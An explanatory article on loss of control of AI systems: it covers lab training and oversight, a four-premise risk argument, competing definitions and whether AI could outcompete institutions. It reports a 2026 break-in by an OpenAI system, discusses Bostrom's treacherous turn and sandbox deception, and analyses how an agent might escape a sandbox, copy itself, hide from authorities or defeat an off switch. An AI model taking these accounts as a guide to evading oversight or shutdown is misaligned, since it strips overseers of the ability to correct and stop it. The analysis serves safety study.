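# Loss of control of AI systems more capable than the institutions meant to oversee them

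## The argument and the background it needs

Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an artificial intelligence (AI) system can no longer direct, limit or stop it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Most of the concern is about a few companies, called labs in the field, that develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a company loses control of an ordinary product, a regulator or the police can step in. A lab might, however, lose control of a system that can outperform those institutions when they are opposed, for example by hiding better than they can search.

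Scientists disagree about how seriously to take loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Nathan Gardels saw the break-in as a theoretical worry come true.

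### How a lab makes an agent

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The lab sets the weights through training rather than by hand, and training has two main stages.

In pretraining, the lab feeds the network an immense collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. For text, the network predicts the next fragment of a passage, a program compares the prediction with the real fragment, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

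The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful, partly by training it to imitate good examples. The part of post-training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, the score comes from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can grade the attempts, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. In both cases, developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they have to test the model to find out what behaviour the training produced. Labs also train models to write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

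On its own, a model only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, through software that carries out the instructions in the model's output and feeds the results back in. An agent given the task of fixing a bug in a program, for example, opens the relevant files, runs the program to reproduce the bug, edits a line, runs the tests and tries again. It may continue for hours, and no person approves each step. How much an agent could do depends on its access (the channels through which it can act, such as an internet connection) and its permissions (what the operator has authorised it to do, such as spend money or open accounts).

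A trained model's weights are a file, which a lab can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. It can then run many copies at once, each on its own task or all on a shared one. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, counts this among the reasons why a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people. He points out that the copies can pool what each has learned. Copying also makes a model harder to stop. An operator can end a process, cancel its passwords or cut the power to a building, which stops every copy there, but a copy on somebody else's computer keeps running.

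Labs use a new model internally before they release it. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattack, which they say was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During this period, staff test the model's safety and improve it. But Kwon and Casper (2026), who study the regulation of internal deployment, warn that a system in internal use can have privileged access to infrastructure and weaker safeguards than a public product. A lab could therefore lose control of a system that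 nobody outside the company has examined.

### Who oversees the system

An overseer is any person, team, agency or AI monitor whose job is to check a system and correct it. Five groups share this job, and they are listed below in roughly the order they would learn of a problem.

The first overseers of an AI agent are the lab's own staff, who can read its logs and chain of thought, use other AI models to monitor it for suspicious actions, withdraw its permissions, retrain the model or switch it off. Many labs have also made written commitments about when to take such steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies share components such as capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risk, security for the model's weights, safeguards on use, and conditions for halting a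 planned release. These commitments are largely voluntary, and a lab can rewrite its own policy.

Outside evaluators include Apollo Research; METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do; and the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. They test models for dangerous abilities and report what they find, but they mostly inspect what the lab agrees to show them. They cannot fine a lab or switch anything off. Outsiders know least about systems that labs use only internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this gap among the obstacles to oversight.

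Regulators can demand information and impose or seek fines. Apollo Research notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. It also requires them to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can call on a company to withdraw a model from the market and can fine one that refuses. It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model still in internal use. Kwon and Casper found that some of the rules enacted or proposed in 2025 cover only external deployment, while others exempt research without saying where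 research ends and operational use begins.

Police and prosecutors act on crimes. With a warrant, police can search a lab's offices, seize computers and arrest people. Prosecutors can charge the company or its employees, and a court can order a data centre operator to disconnect machines. These powers apply to people and property, so to act against a model, investigators first have to establish which machines it is running on and who controls them.

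Intelligence and military agencies are the last resort. They can intercept communications, and they can break into computers abroad, where domestic police have no authority. They can also use force, up to destroying a data centre.

The lab's staff know a system best and can stop it with the least damage. An army can wreck the machines, but it would probably know little about the model running on them and would also take down whatever else depended on those machines. So the damage done in regaining control depends on who acts and how early.

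### The argument in four premises

The argument that a lab could lose control of a system beyond anyone's power to recover it runs as follows.

1. A lab could build a system that outcompetes the strongest institutions, meaning that it does better than they do at the tasks on which the two would be opposed.
2. The system could pursue something its developers do not want.
3. The lab's methods could fail to prevent this or to notice it in time.
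4. Outside institutions could not then restore control at a bearable cost.

If all four hold for the same system at once, the lab has lost control of it and nobody else can regain control without causing harm that people would hardly accept. For example, cutting off a whole country's cloud computing might stop every copy of a model there, but hospitals and banks run on the same machines.

That last condition, "the same system at the same time", does a good deal of work. Four separate possibilities do not add up to one joint possibility. A lab might be able to build a very capable system, and some systems might pursue unwanted aims, without any single system doing both. Written as a probability, the conclusion has the form

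P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3),

where each factor takes the earlier premises as settled. The premises are also unlikely to be independent. A system good enough at hiding to defeat a security agency may be good enough to defeat the lab's own tests, in which case the first premise makes the third more likely. Someone who rejects the argument needs to break only one link, and critics pick different ones. One may hold that no software could outdo a state which controls the electricity, another that training reliably produces harmless systems, and a third that a competent lab would notice trouble while it was still small.

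The claims about what a lab could build and what the system could pursue (premises 1 and 2) are mainly about technology, specifically what training can produce. But "outcompetes" is a comparison, so it also depends on how good the institutions are. The claim that outside institutions could not restore control (premise 4) is mainly about organisations' legal powers, speed, skill and willingness to accept losses.

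Premise 3 covers two causes of failure. A lab could fail because no known test can detect the problem, or because it had a good test but ran out of patience. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats these causes separately. Its section on "rogue AIs" covers the technical difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. Its section on "organizational risks" covers accidents like those that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle Challenger, which a weak safety culture can cause. The paper treats competition between companies and between nations as another source of risk, because it can push a developer to deploy a system it knows is unsafe.

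Competition also affects the "in time" part of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Gardels quotes, distinguishes the point when people no longer have a say in what happens from an earlier point, when too little time remains to solve the control problem first. Russell says most of the people he talks to believe the earlier point has already passed. The headline on Gardels' article is stronger than this. Russell adds that people inside the companies tell him they are not really working on the control problem, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do.

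Bengio makes a related argument that shows, by comparison, what the four premises add. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer with human-level learning ability would surpass people. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI with its own goals, and that such a system would be potentially dangerous to humanity unless those goals guaranteed human well-being. He concedes that "could" does not mean "will".

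The four-premise argument assumes less about capability, since a system might evade a police force without being smarter than all humans at everything. But it has to show more about defences, because both the lab's and the state's must fail. Bengio's analogy between misaligned AI and corporations suggests why both layers matter. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods but rewards them for profit, so they find loopholes. This led to monopoly and pollution until legislators passed laws against them, so outside institutions did catch up, at least in part.

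### Where the argument comes from

The premises are much older than today's AI labs. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) suggested that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

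Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based his argument on machines that already existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using records of past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought a machine could escape human control without being more intelligent than people, because speed could be enough. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This is an early form of the claim that an AI lab might not notice a loss of control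 in time.

Wiener's paper also contains the claim about unwanted aims. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected machines to carry out instructions just as literally. He wrote that a machine that learned to fight from war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty, since the score may not match what people want.

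*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives a reason why capability might rise very fast. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd because it relies on the machine for the instructions for controlling it.

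The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the fate of humans could come to depend on a machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. His main addition was a reason to doubt tests of a system's behaviour. He imagines researchers who test a system in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. The system behaves well, and better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. But a weak system with unwanted aims may have every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to succeed without cooperating. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of safety, because a safe system and an unsafe one would both show it.

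The turn can happen without a long-laid plan. In another of Bostrom's examples, the system's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, and everyone is satisfied. Then it becomes capable enough to find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully. Whether anyone could stop it then depends on whether it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that all resistance fails. Premise 4 requires less, because it allows that resistance might succeed, but with losses nobody could bear.

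## What counts as loss of control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control, and definitions differ on how large the losses must be and who must bear them. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". The loosest definition includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails, while the strictest is limited to something like human extinction.

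### Four working definitions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established, published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, in September 2026. Under the definition in the press release for that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they cannot dependably direct, limit or stop it. This definition sets no minimum for harm, duration or cost, so it would include a system that ignored its operators for an afternoon and caused little harm.

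The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which one or more general-purpose AI systems must operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents by which of these two conditions applies to recovery, and adopts the wording on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. It may not, because a self-copying program that nobody could remove would fit the wording even if it did little damage.

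The second half of the definition was different in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that edition as describing systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The change matters for the four-premise argument because the new wording covers a case that the old wording might not. If a government could stop a system by shutting down a country's cloud computing, it would have a clear path to regaining control, but taking that path would be ruinous.

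In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Elsewhere, the report describes reverting the system itself, which the operator should be able to return to a previous safe state. These requirements are quite different, because a lab can often restore an earlier version of an agent without being able to undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails.

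The IST report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen warning signs, such as deception or attempts to avoid shutdown, only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 covers consistent patterns, and level 4 covers widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. Corrective measures stop working only at level 5. The lower levels therefore measure how much evidence of danger has built up, and people could still be fully in control at level 3.

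Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade events instead of drawing a single line. From a review of 130 works, Apollo Research, where they work, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed them on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fell into three groups:

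- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. The economic damage stays below the level at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts an event as national.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

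Stix and colleagues point out that the boundaries are approximate. They also used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, which makes it hard for a case to rate high on one and low on the other. A permanent loss of control that left people alive and fairly comfortable has no obvious place in the scheme, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that irreversible cases need not end in extinction or catastrophe.

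Lawmakers have used the term even more broadly. A US Senate bill from September 2025, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise, applies it to a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this definition includes many ordinary software faults.

### Who loses control, and for how long

Definitions of loss of control differ partly on who has to lose it. Under the IST definition it is the operator, while under the Safety Report's it is everyone. A user can lose control of an agent that the lab can still switch off remotely, and a lab can lose control of one that the police can still disconnect. The conclusion of the four-premise argument holds only when all of them lose control.

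The definitions also conflate duration with reversibility. An agent that escapes control for ten minutes can irreversibly expose a secret, while one that runs unsupervised for a year on a forgotten server might leave nothing behind once somebody deletes it. "Reversible" itself can mean that people can regain control of the system, that they can undo what it did, or that they can afford to do either.

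Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, following Bengio, distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, intentionally or not, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Stronger containment helps against a system that hides or resists, but it does little for a company whose staff approve every request without reading it. Passive loss is also harder to notice, since a system that nobody checks may be behaving well.

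Loss of control is therefore a matter of degree. The definition behind the four-premise argument takes its verbs from the UN panel and its cost criterion from the Safety Report, but anyone using it still has to specify who has lost control and for how long.

### Misuse, malfunction and dependence

When a criminal uses an AI agent to steal money, the theft is misuse rather than loss of control, because the criminal still controls the agent. The difference matters to investigators because arresting the criminal or seizing their passwords may end the attack. The distinction is less clear when somebody deliberately releases a system that they can't call back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, counts deliberate release as a way that loss of control can happen. It seems fair to call such a case misuse at the moment of release and loss of control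 afterwards.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something its developers did not intend. Unlike ordinary malfunction, it can get worse as the system becomes more competent. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's brief on this point. A traditional AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misreads a request or makes a random mistake, and developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. But if a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning can make it more effective at reaching that goal.

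Bengio describes a route to loss of control that involves three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Stix and colleagues argue that what they call pure malfunctions, which involve no misaligned goal, could also cause loss of control once a system has enough access and authority. That seems right, because operators who can't interrupt a faulty program running a power grid have lost control of it whether or not it has anything resembling a goal. Loss of control is a state that either misalignment or malfunction may produce.

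Gradual dependence is the hardest of the three to classify. According to *Signals in the Noise*, control can be lost gradually through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain. A reasonable test is whether people could still change course with a level of disruption they would accept. A hospital that relies on AI scheduling but could return to paper within a day is dependent but still in control. If it dismisses everyone who knew how to use the paper system, changing course becomes harder, even though the software has not changed.

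### Control as a matter of having enough responses

None of these definitions explains what control itself is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on cybernetics, management and control engineering to define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, and goals achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery.

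On this account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of the people or subsystems that do the work must fit the overall goal. An overseer can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other three. For instance, it might have an excellent emergency plan but logs that leave out the agent's most important actions.

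People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges can no longer reliably do what they set out to do even though no AI system has taken over the court. The drawback of this account is that it is broad. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for loss of control in their sense has long existed and does not require superintelligence. A lab with a runaway agent has a narrower problem, but the same four requirements apply.

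The requirement of variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of distinguishable states. The law is roughly that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different things the controlled system can do.

Suppose an agent in a sandbox has six routes to the internet, and each needs its own fix, such as closing a connection or cancelling a password. The overseer has time for one fix per attempt and wants the agent to stay inside and carry on with its work. With all six fixes, and logs that show which route the agent is trying, the overseer can block every attempt. With only three fixes, half of the agent's attempts succeed if it picks routes at random, and all of them succeed if it can work out which routes have no fix.

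Besides having the fixes, the overseer must be able to tell which one to use. If the overseer has all six fixes again, but the logs produce only three kinds of alarm, each shared by two routes, a settled policy can assign only one fix to each alarm. It therefore still covers only three of the six routes.

Speed has a similar effect. If the agent can try any one of 6 routes or any two together, it has 21 options, of which 6 are single attempts and 15 are pairs. An overseer with time for only one fix can stop any of the 6 single attempts but none of the 15 pairs.

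The general rule takes only a few lines. Let D be the number of different states the system can produce, R the number of responses the overseer has, and K the number of outcomes the overseer would accept. Assume that no response turns two different states into the same acceptable outcome. Each response can then deal with at most K states, and all the responses together can deal with at most R × K. To deal with every state, the overseer needs

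R × K ≥ D, or equivalently R ≥ D / K.

If the agent has six routes and only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer needs at least six responses. If the overseer would also accept a second outcome, such as the agent staying inside but abandoning its task, three responses might be enough.

The overseer's ability therefore matters as much as the system's. A more capable agent can find more routes, which raises D. Better tools, faster staff and AI monitors let the overseer use more responses in time, so the same agent could be under control at one lab and out of control at another. A lab can also lower D by restricting a system's permissions to the minimum its task requires, as Stix and colleagues recommend. The arithmetic's weakness is that a real overseer doesn't know D, since an agent that is better than its overseers at finding routes may find one that nobody had counted.

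The rule does not apply to an off switch, which breaks the rule's assumption because one response turns all six states into the same outcome, in which the agent is off. If that outcome is acceptable, the overseer only needs to know that something is wrong, not which route the agent is trying. A person who would lose every game to a chess computer can still unplug it. A system can therefore be far more capable than its overseers and remain under their control.

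The off switch has to work in every state the system can reach. It fails if the system has disabled it, or if a copy of the system is running on somebody else's machine. Someone also has to know to use it in time. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped production on any day, but he didn't know that he should. And people must be able to accept the consequences of turning the system off.

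### Four test cases

The table below applies the four definitions to four hypothetical cases. In the botnet case, the machines run copies of an AI agent and nobody commands them any more.

| Case | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a user's email despite orders to stop | Yes, briefly | No | Yes, if there is no backup | Deviation |
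| A botnet that nobody can remove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bounded, if the damage is great |
| An agent escapes for two days before staff stop it | Yes, for up to two days | Only if recovery was extremely costly | Yes, for harm that staff could not prevent or undo | Deviation or Bounded, depending on the damage |
| An obedient system that nobody can afford to switch off | No | No | No | None yet |

In the email case, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox, sees it deleting messages and types an order to stop. The agent carries on until the user gets to the computer and closes the program. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about defence operations, proposes a test that fits this case well: whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires. The user could not, so control failed for that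 one operation, whether or not the agent "meant" to disobey. But the user regained control after a few minutes. Calling this loss of control without saying who lost it and for how long would put it in the same class as a disaster.

A botnet is a network of computers that malicious software has taken over, usually without their owners' knowledge. Most botnets are controlled by a person, so they are cases of misuse, however hard they are to remove. If that person disappears and the software keeps spreading by itself, nobody controls it, but the Safety Report's definition would still exclude it because a conventional botnet isn't a general-purpose AI system. If the software were instead copies of an AI agent that nobody controlled, the definition would apply. If such a botnet did little damage, it would be too persistent for Deviation and not harmful enough for Bounded loss of control, so it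 would fall between the two degrees.

The two-day escape resembles the July incident at OpenAI, which Stuart Russell cited as an example of "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He was using the term in its broad sense, which includes temporary losses. It's less clear how "cannot stop" applies to the hours before anyone at a lab has noticed, since staff might have been able to end the escape at once had they known about it. In terms of the control loop, their intervention was sound but their sensing failed, and control requires both, so they did not have it. This is evidence for premise 3, that a lab's methods can fail to prevent or notice trouble in time. It is not an example of premise 4, because people regained control, and the consequences were bearable unless the damage was extreme.

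An AI system could run a country's hospitals and electricity supply and obey every instruction, including one to shut down, but nobody would give that instruction because patients would die. People would not have lost control of this system, because they could still easily direct and limit it, but they would have lost a practical off switch. That loss may never matter as long as the system keeps obeying. If a fault or a misaligned goal then appears, shutting the system down will already be too harmful, and the operators will have to find a separate response to each thing it does. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced system already has, or could acquire, enough access, authority and capability for a single trigger to cause a loss of control.

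## What it would take for an AI system to outcompete an institution

The first premise of the argument is that a lab could build a system that outcompetes the strongest institutions. To do this, an escaped system would only have to keep copies of itself running and hidden, and obtain whatever it needed to continue, while the authorities tried to find those copies and shut them down. It would not have to be better than the police at managing traffic, appearing in court or training recruits, which take up much of a police force's time. The system would have the advantage of needing only one copy to survive, but the authorities would be helped by the fact that every copy runs on hardware that somebody owns, in a building that somebody can enter.

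### What an institution's strength consists of

An agency such as a national police force has at least eight sources of strength. The table compares what a very capable AI system could supply for itself with what it would have to get from people.

| Source of strength | What the system could supply | What it would have to get from people |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours | Copies that work day and night | Chips and electricity |
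| Speed | Fast reading, writing and programming | Physical work, which goes no faster for an AI system |
| Coordination | Copies with the same training that can share notes in seconds | A network connection that nobody cuts |
| Information | Most published knowledge | Case files, intercepted calls, informants |
| Money | Online work, or fraud | Customers or victims, and somewhere to keep the proceeds |
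| Legal authority | None | A person or company that has it |
| Physical force | Only machines it can operate remotely | Hired or deceived helpers |
| Public trust | Persuasive text and speech | People's willingness to believe it |

With enough computers, a system could match an agency in hours worked, speed and coordination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a collection of capable agents effectively turns capital into labour, so power will depend on how good the AI systems are and how many chips they can run on. Whoever owns the chips can therefore partly control how strong the system gets.

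Access to information only partly favours AI systems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use what other people have discovered, built and organised. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at using this shared knowledge. But Bob's power also depends on other people employing him, paying him and listening to him, and people can refuse to do any of this for a machine. Agencies also hold much knowledge that they have never published.

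An AI system could borrow, buy or steal the powers it lacks. It borrows authority when a manager approves a payment it recommends, buys physical help when it hires a technician who thinks the client is human, and steals access when it logs in with somebody else's password. Most of these substitutes stop working once someone discovers them. The technician can call the police, the owner of the password can change it, and a forged court order works only until someone calls the court. By contrast, an agency can use its powers openly for years, and other organisations will usually help it.

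### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. Bostrom imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter than humans by roughly as much as humans are smarter than other animals.

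Speed, numbers and quality of thinking would help an AI system against an agency in different ways. If an agent can move to a new machine in a minute and it takes a day to get a warrant for the old one, the police will arrive too late, however clever they are. Numbers help with work that splits into independent pieces, such as checking a million websites for the same weakness. Quality matters for problems that more staff would not solve, which might include finding a flaw in an encryption method that mathematicians have studied for decades.

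Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the three in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies that work separately or together, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

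The essay is mainly about the good such a system could do, for example in medicine, but much of it deals with what would slow the geniuses down. Experiments take time, some data does not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits get in the way. The same obstacles would slow a system with harmful aims, except that it might ignore the laws. The comparison with a country is incomplete, because a data centre has no territory, army or courts of its own and stands on the territory of a state that does.

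### What the staff-hours comparison is worth

It is easy to produce a number that makes an agency look small. Suppose it employs 38,000 people, roughly the size of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who each work 2,000 hours a year:

38,000 × 2,000 = 76 million hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 30,000 copies of an agent that never stop would work

30,000 × 8,760 = 262.8 million hours,

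or about 3.5 times as many. The FBI's total includes analysts, technicians and office staff as well as investigators, so the gap in investigators' hours would be wider still.

But this compares time spent, and what matters is work done. Let *a* be the share of the agents' hours that turns into useful results, and *b* the same share for the agency's staff. The ratio of useful hours is then

3.5 × *a* / *b*,

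and the agents are ahead only if *a* is more than about 29% of *b*.

Errors reduce *a* twice, because failed work is wasted and someone has to check all the work to find the failures. If 80% of the agents' tasks succeed, and checking a result takes half as long as producing it, each hour of useful work takes 1.5 / 0.8, or nearly 1.9, hours of agent time. If the agents also spend 30% of their time coordinating with one another, *a* falls to about 37%, and their advantage over a perfectly efficient agency shrinks from 3.5 to 1.3. But no agency is perfectly efficient. If half of its staff's hours go on meetings and fruitless leads, the ratio rises to 2.6. Plausible assumptions can put the agents almost anywhere from slightly behind the agency to far ahead of it.

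Checking could take much more work than this example assumes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recently used AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the easiest method to set up, having a model read the source code, produced the most reports of serious problems. Many turned out to be less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Sorting them required the most experienced engineers, and this method took the most human time overall.

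Copies of one model can also share a blind spot. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If three copies always overlook the same errors, 20% will still get through. A staff of 38,000 people with different training has some protection against this, although people in one organisation pick up one another's habits too.

Working more hours can be a disadvantage for a system in hiding. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that could expose it, such as a careless login, only once in every million hours. The 30,000 agents, working 262.8 million hours a year, would make about 263 such mistakes, or five a week. Noticing any one of them would give investigators a lead. The system may therefore be better able to stay hidden with fewer copies, but it would then give up its advantage in working hours.

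Extra workers also do little to speed up a job whose steps have to follow one another. If a tenth of the job must happen in sequence, no number of workers can make the whole job more than ten times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Grace makes a similar point about brilliance, using the Manhattan Project, which still took about a hundred thousand people several years with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century.

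Legal powers do not fit into the calculation. A detective with a court order can obtain a customer's records from a cloud company, while an AI agent might spend thousands of hours trying to break in and never get them. But the detective's agency needs those records to find the system, and the system may not need them to hide. The agency's legal powers therefore partly make up for searching being harder than hiding.

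An agency can't put all its staff on one case. If 1,000 of them search for the system, they have 2 million hours a year, and the 30,000 agents have 131 times as many. The searchers can call on other police forces, banks and network operators, but whether these would respond quickly enough depends on how prepared they are. The ratio of 3.5 is mainly a reason to stop assuming that a big agency must have more labour available than an AI system, and is little help in predicting which would win.

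### Corporations and states as superhuman systems

In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Miles, like Bengio, compares corporations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. On this view, corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence, because they outperform individuals at many mental tasks and have aims of their own.

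Grace turns this comparison into an objection. She takes the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably seize control of the future and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Most of the steps still hold. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite humanity's, and they seek power. Yet people have so far been able to manage the problems they cause. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, she says, the original argument needs to include these properties and how they apply to AI.

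Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a corporation is superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. Boeing can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

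The reply also relies on a technical notion of efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two kinds, both relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own standards, as the best one you can think of. A very strong chess program is instrumentally efficient within chess relative to most people, since they can't suggest a better move. Corporations routinely fail this test, because employees and even outsiders can often see a better plan than the one the company is following.

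Yudkowsky adds that a corporation thinks no faster than its staff, and that its staff have interests of their own. An executive who could go to prison may refuse to do what is best for the company. The company also faces rivals of similar size and governments larger than itself. A superintelligence could be much faster than its opponents, run copies that cooperate perfectly, and improve how it thinks, which no company can do for its employees' brains.

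Corporations may be the wrong comparison. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. The most powerful organisations should pose the greatest risks, as should the most powerful AI systems. States are a less comforting example than companies, because several killed millions of people in the 20th century, and it took wars to stop some of them. When a state is restrained, it is usually by other states or by its own people, including officials and soldiers who refuse orders.

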